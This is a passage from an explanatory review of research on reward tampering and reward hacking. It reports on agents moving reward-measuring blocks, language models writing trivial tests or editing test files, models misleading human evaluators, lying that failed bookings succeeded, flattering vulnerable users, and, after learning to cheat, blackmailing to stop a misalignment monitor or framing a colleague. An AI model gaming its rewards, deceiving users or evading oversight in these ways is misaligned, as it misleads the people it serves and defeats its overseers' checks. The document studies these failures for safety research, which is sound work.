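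In a small example from the paper, a policy can work, which has a true rating of 1, or tamper, which has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to the reading. Suppose the policy tampers 20% of the time. Without decoupling, the reading is 10 for tampering and 1 for working. With decoupling, tampering adds 2 on average to the reading for either action, so the average reading is 3 for working and 2 for tampering. The update then favours working by 1, which is the true difference.

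The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the approver rates. An action that raises only its own rating violates this assumption, for example by persuading the approver that actions of its kind are good. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It doesn't strictly hold in REALab either, so the experiments also test whether decoupling works when the assumption is somewhat violated.

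### Moved blocks in the Unlock Door task

In the main task, small apples earn 1 each. A large apple earns 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The large apple is behind a locked door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues count an episode as tampering if the reading ever differs from the true value by more than 10. The return in the table is the total true reward in an episode.

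| Training method | What the learner receives | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Reward read from the blocks, with credit for later rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradient | Rating of the action taken, read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | Rating of an independently drawn action, read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |
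| Learning from untouched reward | True reward, delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Moving from standard learning to approval changes both the kind of feedback and the span of time over which credit passes. The approval agents pushed blocks that lay on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for them. The two approval methods differ only in which action the approver rates. In both, the agent can push the blocks, and pushing them changes the number, so the drop from 18% to 6% can be attributed to how credit is assigned. This comparison is the cleanest manipulation of the feedback loop among the experiments considered here.

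Comparison with the agent that learns from untouched reward explains the remaining 6%. That agent's reward never passes through the blocks, so it gains nothing by moving them, yet it still disturbs them in 6% of episodes. This is the by-product rate, which comes from how the agent moves about and collects apples. When the researchers penalised this agent using a learned tampering detector, the rate fell to 2% and the return fell only slightly, to 14.4, so the task doesn't require the disturbance. Under decoupled approval, the feedback does pass through the blocks, but the agent disturbs them no more often than the one learning from untouched reward.

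The exact match deserves some caution, partly because the researchers replaced the human approver with a network taken from the agent trained on untouched reward. The network's ratings reflect that agent's preferences, including its indifference to the blocks, so a similar rate is partly expected. The network also knew the task far better than a human approver might, and a person would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. Each result averages only two seeds. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds for most methods, but by 20% across three seeds for standard learning.

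Penalising detected tampering did not stop the agent trained with standard learning from tampering when the reward was still stored in the blocks. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. Training had favoured getting a high reward reading without detection rather than leaving the blocks alone.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approver's ratings did discourage tampering. Standard learning tampered in 68% of episodes, but both policy-gradient methods that used approval tampered in only 1%, so decoupling did not reduce tampering further.

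### When the policy itself creates a correlation

Uesato and colleagues also tried decoupling with Q-learning, which here estimates ratings instead of rewards. This version needs a correction that makes larger updates for actions the algorithm rarely queries. Agents tampered in 26% of Unlock Door episodes without decoupling, 19% with decoupling but no correction, and 12% with both.

This happens because the policy changes during training. While it favors pushing blocks, the agent often pushes them and often asks for a rating of pushing. The corruption then raises that rating, even though the query didn't cause the corruption. While the policy favors working, ratings of working usually arrive uncorrupted. The estimates combine ratings from both periods, so pushing can look better than it is.

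The logarithm in the policy gradient's formula already provides a correction of this kind. In the two-action example, Uesato and colleagues ran each Q-learning method 100 times. The estimates favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none without decoupling. The 12% in Unlock Door is still twice the by-product rate, possibly because the correction is less effective with neural networks.

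### Stopping credit between steps

An agent can also set up a high reward several steps in advance. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested training in which each step gets credit only for its own reward. That reward can include an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, but the overseer must not base the prediction on what actually happened afterwards. In a causal diagram, later states and rewards then no longer lie on a path to the earlier step's utility, so the control incentive on them disappears.

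In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. A fixed model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward is the share of Gemini's tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Easy tests therefore make a high program reward easier to earn. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards for both and ten seeds for each.

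After about 500 steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test ten times and a wrong program that passed it. For a sorting problem, the list in the test was already sorted and the program returned it unchanged. The training reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate tests that the model hadn't written. Training with MONA led to lower training reward but better programs. Models in both groups tried writing easy tests during training, so the difference isn't simply due to a lack of exploration. To leave room for improvement, the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, which the researchers think affected exploration in subtle ways.

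In the second experiment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

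Across five seeds, MONA reached roughly this limit and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. The monitor had given both models almost no penalty.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of that penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still made none. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. If so, that tendency, rather than the penalty, kept explicit references out of the summaries, although anyone watching the low penalties would probably have credited the monitor.

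Farquhar and colleagues also restored the link by having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using the decision's score as approval for the summary. Credit still covered only one step, but the approval now depended on the outcome, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

The third experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns a reward of 1, and the episode is supposed to end after the first box. A camera monitors the hole to enforce this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The agent did this more often when training counted rewards further into the future. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction, uses results released with the original code, which show an exploitation rate of 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA with exact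 approval. When the approval had to be learned, the reproduction's best calibrated run showed no exploitation, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents exploitation only by steering the agent away from it early in training. They started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This supports the explanation based on credit.

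The researchers also describe an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by taking turns to win at a very low price. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents found ways to coordinate and earned higher rewards, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which had long episodes and two agents learning at once. The agents had an incentive to coordinate and tried it, but training didn't make the behaviour stable.

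### Language models graded by code

For a coding agent, the reward channel is mostly software. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models by deliberately giving them the opportunity to tamper, and later experiments have taken the same approach. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, the model can write to the environment that evaluates its answers, but the researchers don't prompt it to use this access.

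Besides tampering with a grader, a model may exploit it by copying a leaked solution or writing a program that works only for the examples it has seen. These exploits don't change the reward channel, but they raise the reward without the ability the developer wanted to train. For any of these exploits, the obvious experiment is to retrain the model with a repaired grader and compare the results with those from the flawed one. Work published in 2025 and 2026 includes most parts of this experiment, but few papers seem to report matched exploit rates from before and after a repair.

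*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming in environments with and without a loophole. It counted an answer as an exploit if the answer earned reward only while the loophole existed, which applies the logic of a retraining comparison to a single answer. The researchers kept training each loophole model until it earned more than the matching model trained without the loophole, and only then classed it as a hacking model. This is a good way to obtain models that exploit a flaw, but it can't show how often a flaw leads to exploitation.

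*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer in design. It trained models on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a grader that accepted certain shortcuts, and trained control models in the same environment with every known flaw patched. It mainly examines how exploitation affects a model's wider conduct. *SimHack* (2026) instead varies the conditions under which exploiting a flaw earns reward. On 992 problems, models could earn reward by rewriting the tests, and the researchers tried 31 settings, varying factors such as problem order and learning rate. On another 950, the prompt showed example tests whose answers a model could copy into its program, and the researchers repeated training with ten seeds per model. These suites can help predict when exploitation begins, but without a repaired grader they can't show how much of it depends on the reward.

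In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models solved arithmetic puzzles in an environment where they could edit the test file. In one experiment, the training prompt mentioned this loophole, and both models exploited it in nearly 100% of training attempts. When the researchers removed that line from the prompt at test time, exploitation almost disappeared. The weights were the same with and without the line, so the comparison shows which prompts trigger the learned behaviour. It doesn't test whether training with a sound grader would have produced that behaviour.

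### Repairs during development

Developers repair graders for more practical reasons, and their reports give an idea of how often models exploit the flaws. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), models used leaked reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts in one coding environment, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. Attempts that used a leak were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as the others. Training updates act on this kind of difference in success, though leaks may also have been more common for some problems than for others. The developers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

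*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's history, which could contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5%. Its remedy for edited tests is the one described earlier for the coding agent, but the system also withholds the tests until grading. The rates were measured before the remedy was applied, so they show that the behaviour was common enough for training to act on, but not how far it fell once it stopped earning reward.

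In another LEGO-RL fault, which affected 2.5% of cases, the grader itself applied the reference solution before running the tests, whatever the agent had done. If every attempt at a problem then passes, R₁ − R₀ is zero for anything the agent does, so the false reward does not select for any particular behaviour. *X-Coder* (2026) similarly notes that errors from mislabelled tests can partly cancel in GRPO if they shift the scores of all eight attempts at a problem equally.

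Developers often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change fixed the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that passed tests by finding published fixes. Its developers added training examples based on these cases, prepared the environments to prevent leaks, and audited attempts throughout training. To deal with a lenient grader, the Maco-RL team added stricter checks, shortened attempts and gave zero reward for malformed tool calls. Training was stable for the next 100 steps.

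A repair may also fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used one model to find wrong programs that pass a task's tests, another to write stricter tests, and a third to judge whether the new tests blocked the exploit. The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but rerunning the exploits showed that only one was. In a retraining comparison based on the other six, both runs would still have rewarded the exploit, so the comparison would have found no difference, however strongly the reward favoured it.

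Some shortcuts appear even when they earn nothing. *X-Coder* examines 700 attempts by its trained model at a programming benchmark and finds a shortcut in 60 of them (8.6%). Most of the 60 stored the answers to the sample cases, and 59 failed all the hidden tests. These 59 make up 44% of the 134 failed attempts, so the model seems to fall back on shortcuts when it can't solve a problem. The 8.6% may not be a by-product rate like the 6% in REALab, because the shortcut might have earned reward at some point during training. The benchmark only shows what the finished model does, so settling this would require a control run in which the shortcut never earned reward.

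### The same effect under different credit

In the Unlock Door experiment, a push moves a block the same distance whichever algorithm trains the agent. Training selects for the push when the reading it changes is credited to the push, but not when that reading is credited to an independently drawn query. Likewise, an easy test makes the next program easier to write under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credits that benefit to the test.

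Changing how training assigns credit doesn't help with every exploit. Decoupling works only if the corruption treats all queries alike, and MONA requires the exploit to take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their programming model could still write code that merely returns the expected answers, because the model writes the code and receives the reward for it in the same step. The same problem arises with the coding agent's edited test if a single reward covers the whole attempt. In that case, the developer has to stop the edit from affecting the reward.

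## Experiments on effects upon raters and users

When people grade a model's work, their judgement is part of the reward channel. A developer can't restore a rater's beliefs before grading the way they can restore an edited test file. A model can sway a rater's current judgement, for example by defending a wrong answer so well that a hurried rater accepts it. It can also change how a person judges later answers, as when someone who has read months of flattery starts to find plain answers cold. It can even change people who never rate anything, such as a colleague who is forwarded an answer by a user.

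How the developer collects ratings determines which of these effects can influence the updates. With a frozen reward model, the developer collects ratings once, trains the reward model on them, and then trains the policy without collecting more. With repeated rounds, people rate the latest model's outputs, the developer retrains the reward model on the new ratings, and the policy then trains against it. With live user feedback, users rate their own conversations, perhaps with a thumbs up or down, and the algorithm trains on those ratings.

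| Arrangement | Credit for swaying a judgement as someone makes it | Credit for changing a person's later judgements | Credit for changing people who never rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | None for swaying anyone now. Features that went with approval in the old ratings earn credit | None | None |
| Repeated rounds of fresh ratings | Yes, to outputs like the one that swayed the rater | None to the output for causing the change. The new ratings credit whatever the rater now prefers | None |
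| Live user feedback | Yes | Yes, if the later ratings count towards the same conversation | None, unless the effect on them changes a user's rating in time |

When the reward model is frozen, the policy trains without new human ratings. If a confident tone swayed the original raters, the reward model will probably score that tone highly and the policy will come to sound more confident, even if everyone who reads the new outputs finds the tone irritating.

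Lasting changes in raters are harder to classify. Suppose a rater at first gives plain and flattering answers 5 points each, but after a month of reading flattery gives plain answers 5 and flattering ones 7. Training on the new ratings selects for flattery but not for changing tastes, because a flattering answer gains the same 2 points whether or not it shifts the rater's taste further. The habit of changing tastes can still spread along with flattery, much as a constructing gene can spread with another gene that its environment favours. If the rater instead becomes equally more generous to every answer, the change favours none of them, and a group baseline cancels it.

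Training on live feedback can reward a reply for a lasting change in the user if the algorithm credits each reply with the total of the user's ratings over the conversation. An early reply that leads the user to give higher ratings is then credited for those later ratings too. After the conversation ends, any further changes in the user's ratings count toward other conversations, as they would with repeated rounds.

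### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after the model was trained against a fixed reward. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

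For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available for its problem.

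After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rate in the table is how often people accepted a wrong output on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Rise in approval, in percentage points |
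|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 |

After training, evaluators approved of the model's outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than chance. They hadn't become lazier; on programming, for example, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

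Training didn't use these verdicts, so it can't have selected for misleading these particular people. It selected for whatever the fixed reward scored highly, and the evaluators made mistakes because they relied on similar signs of quality. In the programming task, the reward depended only on two simple tests, not on anyone's opinion. Still, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complex and harder to read, with fewer helper functions.

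The features that earned reward meet the condition of differential benefit, because a convincing argument or a program that passes simple tests raises only its own score. Misleading people later does not add to that score.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the claim that the flawed reward caused the problem, but the experiment is less precise than a retraining comparison because it replaces the whole reward instead of blocking one way of getting it.

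### A disputed result

The question-answering half of this evidence has since become weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the policy usually had no way to work it out. Neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check the answer against it. Correctness therefore made little difference to the reward, and training was left to select mostly for answers that sounded right.

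Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld the passages but kept their other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the failure to learn the task, but not, by themselves, why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

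They re-ran only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. An earlier version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, says they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply printed there, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies have to shorten inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article.

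Some raters do work that way. But the experiment is then evidence about feedback from people who can't check an answer, and much weaker evidence about feedback in general. That makes the programming figures the better evidence that a fixed reward can make errors harder for people to catch.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that a model got higher ratings and wrote less trustworthy text after training with human feedback. More than 80% of its responses got a perfect rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. In the Marketplace benchmark, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These measurements can't show whether the misleading language raised the ratings or only accompanied something else that did.

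*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which people's preferences tilt the reward and the tilted reward then makes the model's behaviour drift. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, as GPT-4o did to an extreme degree after an update in April 2025.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user feedback with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through safety training. After each reply, another model rated it from the user's point of view, on a ten-point scale according to a shorter account of the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*. The algorithm added up the ratings in each conversation,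 made the replies in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely, and then collected new conversations with the updated model.

The researchers tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a problem, such as gambling or a temptation to steal, and likes replies that support the harmful behaviour.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals their opinion and likes agreement.
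- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, agree with extreme political views, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

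In these first experiments, every user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest. The result didn't depend on describing the gameable users as gullible.

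An invented example shows how 2% can be enough. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises the rating by 5 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone then lowers the average rating by 2.84 points (0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.84), while encouraging only gameable users raises it by 0.1. In the update formula, R₁ − R₀ depends on the situation s, which here includes the user's background, so training can make the same behaviour more likely with one kind of user and less likely with another.

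This selective behaviour also comes closer to meeting Poulin's criteria for manipulation by parasites than general flattery does, because it fits its target too closely to be a coincidence. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it. So it can exploit weaknesses common among annotators, but it can't adapt to those of one person.

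The two groups are something like a retraining comparison inside a single run, since the harmful behaviour persisted only where it received higher ratings. But the other users gave it lower ratings, so it still affected reward, and the comparison can't show how much harmful behaviour would have appeared with users whose ratings ignored it.

### Where the credit falls

Each conversation in this study begins with a new simulated user, so a reply can't raise the ratings in other conversations. A lie about a booking raises only the score of the conversation that contains it, so the condition of differential benefit holds.

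Most of these replies exploit a user's judgement without changing the user, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper or more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values.

The advice conversations come closer to a lasting change. If the model persuades the simulated user to do something harmful, the user then has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The algorithm credits the whole conversation with the total rating, so those later ratings reinforce the earlier persuasion, which they would not do under MONA. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, and it covers only two turns.

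The therapy conversations also illustrate effects on people who never rate them, such as the victims of the thefts that the model learned to encourage. With respect to these updates, the harm to a victim is a by-product of winning the thief's approval. Making the thief's ratings a more accurate measure of the thief's satisfaction would not help the victim.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the models' scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks had often failed to detect the problem even without the added examples. When only 2% of users were gameable, for example, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

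They also had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale, and in one version they trained the model against the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. Doing so avoided the bad rating for admitting an error and was harder for the filter to recognise. Similarly, in REALab, penalising detected tampering led an agent to tamper without detection.

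In the therapy and political conversations, the filter detected much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations that passed. Removing a conversation removes only that conversation's contribution to the update, so a habit learned from milder examples can still extend to worse ones.

### Whose judgement should count

These experiments use a known correct answer or an obvious harm as the standard. If a model changes what people want, it may be unclear which of their judgements to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four co-authors, represents everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, by a cognitive state θ. The same action can earn a different reward R<sub>θ</sub> in each state. Over H steps, a developer might maximise the expected value of any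 of these sums:

- **Real-time reward,** Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where people judge each step as they are at the time
- **Final reward,** Σ R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where they judge every step as they are at the end
- **Initial reward,** Σ R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where they judge every step as they were at the start

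In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for another and −100 for doing nothing. Over three steps of real-time reward, doing nothing earns 30 points and showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The optimal system therefore converts Bob, against his original wishes. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even over a single step, because the score comes from Bob's preferences after he has been converted.

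Recommenders that use reinforcement learning resemble the real-time case, because clicks come from users as they are at the time. Ordinary training on human ratings may resemble the final case, because people rate an output after it has affected them. Long conversations scored by a frozen reward model can resemble the initial case.

Optimising for initial reward protects Bob if he starts out unconverted. But if he is already a believer when the developer collects his ratings, the optimal system keeps him a believer, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Retraining the reward model may not help, because a believer will ask for the same thing again. Optimising for initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimises for his initial reward encourages him to become one, which leaves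 him unhappy.

Other ways of avoiding unwanted influence have drawbacks too. The developer could use the preferences people would have developed without the system, but this gives up on helping them develop better ones, and some unwanted influence may remain. Forbidding any departure from that natural development may leave the system unable to do anything useful. Counting only the immediate reward rules out long-term plans, including good ones, and can favour clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later. Choosing one privileged set of preferences requires someone to decide which preferences are right.

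The paper also proposes acting only when every version of a person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this rule allows only doing nothing. The same numbers describe Diana. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would object to converting Bob but approve of nudging Diana, so the numbers alone aren't enough to decide which influence is acceptable.

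These results describe optimal behaviour in toy examples, and training may not find that behaviour. If an update credits each step only with its own rating, the first conspiracy theory gets −100 points. This discourages showing it to people like the original Bob, however much the converted Bob would enjoy the rest. If many users are already believers, the same update favours showing them more conspiracy theories, whether or not those theories converted anyone.

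### Longer conversations and real people

Williams and colleagues' main experiments gave the model only one or two turns in each conversation. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. This result is weak evidence about slow influence, because the training algorithm may have failed to learn it.

Later methods handle longer conversations. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two systems from 2025, SWEET-RL and UserRL, that train agents through conversations with simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators on records of real conversations. Their simulated users generate private thoughts and rate the assistant at every turn. Using these ratings as reward worked as well as using ratings from a separate judge model,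 and training took less than half the computation.

More realistic ratings would make such experiments more informative about live feedback. But the simulator's weights would still be fixed, even if the person it imitates can change during a conversation. Training may select for influence that works within that conversation, but if the simulator starts afresh each time, training can't select for changes in a person that would take months of conversations.

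Simulated users may also respond to influence differently from real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares the two. Human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, and each side's sycophancy tended to increase the other's. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, and when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn. A policy trained on conversations with simulated users could learn to influence users who behave differently from the people it will eventually talk to.

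Human studies can be too short to detect lasting changes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent three or ten minutes on each output. The study measured whether they judged the output correctly, but not whether reading many such outputs changed their standards.

A retraining comparison could test for lasting changes in users with two groups of people who talk to a model for several months. In the first run, these long-term users would provide the ratings that train the model. In the second, only people in their first week with it would provide them. Users could change in both runs, but the change could affect the updates only in the first. If flattery grew more in the first run, changed tastes would be a likely reason. To test whether training also selected for changing users' tastes, researchers would have to compare flattering replies that shift a user's taste with equally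 flattering ones that don't, using a measure of taste that doesn't depend on the ratings.

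## Experiments on behaviour that training changed without rewarding it

Training often changes behaviour that no grader or rater scored. Calling such a change a by-product requires evidence both that training caused it and that the changed behaviour was not itself rewarded.

By-products of training can arise in at least three ways. Something inside the model may drive both a rewarded behaviour and an unrewarded one, so that training the first changes the second. An effect may accompany a rewarded behaviour because nothing penalises it. A habit rewarded in training may carry over to settings without reward.

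### Effects that nothing penalises

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small games played on a grid. In one game, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box somewhere the agent could still move it. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 50 at the goal, wherever the box ends up. Two standard learning algorithms learned the shorter route.

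Training selected for short routes here, and the agent trapped the box as a side effect. Adding a few steps to the corner route would test this. If the agent then switched to the other route, route length would explain the trapped box; otherwise, there would have to be another cause.

Language models have far more behaviours that a grader ignores. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured some of them in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They first trained it to follow written rules, such as being honest, and to prefer American companies and certain cheeses. They then trained it in coding environments with exploitable graders. One version of the model then lied more on a standard honesty test. Training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made exploitable, also increased lying, so learning to cheat may not explain the increase.

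The preference for American companies often eroded during later training too, even when the reward didn't oppose the rules, while the preference for cheeses mostly survived. Each set of rules went through only one training run, so these results may not replicate. Still, they show why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to attribute a change in behaviour to an exploit.

### Cheating on tests and misconduct elsewhere

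The best-known evidence that an exploit can affect unrelated behaviour comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on Anthropic's coding tasks with graders that could be fooled. The models learned about the exploits beforehand, from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts added to the training data.

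According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to exploit the graders also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this kind of broad misconduct after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. When the prompt described the exploits as acceptable, a method known as *inoculation prompting*, models still learned to use them but did not develop the broader misconduct.

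Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used four models and six tests of misconduct. In the "monitor disruption" test, the model learns that its company may introduce a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In "frame colleague", a trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a human manager of a violation. The table shows the hinted runs with the most misconduct for three of the models, and every run in which a model learned from documents alone to exploit graders.

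| Model and run | Source of knowledge about exploits | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Hints in the prompt | 2% | 18% | 4.3% |
| Olmo 32B | Hints in the prompt | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hints in the prompt | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
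| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Two tests account for most of the misconduct, and the rates differ a lot between models and runs. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way with the exploits disabled. In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control. Olmo 7B had higher rates, but its result is less clear because its control also drifted towards misconduct. In another experiment combining documents with hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to exploit the graders and its misconduct fell.

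*Shallow Beliefs* found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The paper's misalignment score averages ten measures from the two tests above and from conversations led by an automated auditor. In five runs without an inoculation prompt, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Misconduct rose as the models learned to exploit the tests, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to do so. With an inoculation prompt, models learned the exploit but scored about the same as models that hadn't learned it.

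The control models trained with patched graders also scored lower, but that may be because training barely changed them. The coding problems had incorrect tests, so if the patched version kept those tests, genuine solutions would rarely have passed. Most attempts would then have earned the same reward, and training would have changed the weights very little. The runs with an inoculation prompt are a better comparison, because those models did earn reward by exploiting the tests.

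### How an unrewarded behaviour can change

Nobody framed a colleague during the coding runs, so the updates can't have rewarded it. The update formula shows how they could still make it more likely. Suppose action a earns reward in situation s, and u is an action in another situation s′ that never occurs in training. After one small update, the logarithm of u's probability changes by approximately

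Δ log π(u | s′) ≈ α × (R − b) × Σ<sub>w</sub> [∂ log π(u | s′) / ∂w × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w]

The sum over all the model's weights is positive if the weight changes that make a more likely also make u more likely on balance. R is the reward for a, and the formula contains no reward for u. If cheating on a test and framing a colleague depend on many of the same weights, rewarding the cheating can therefore make both more likely.

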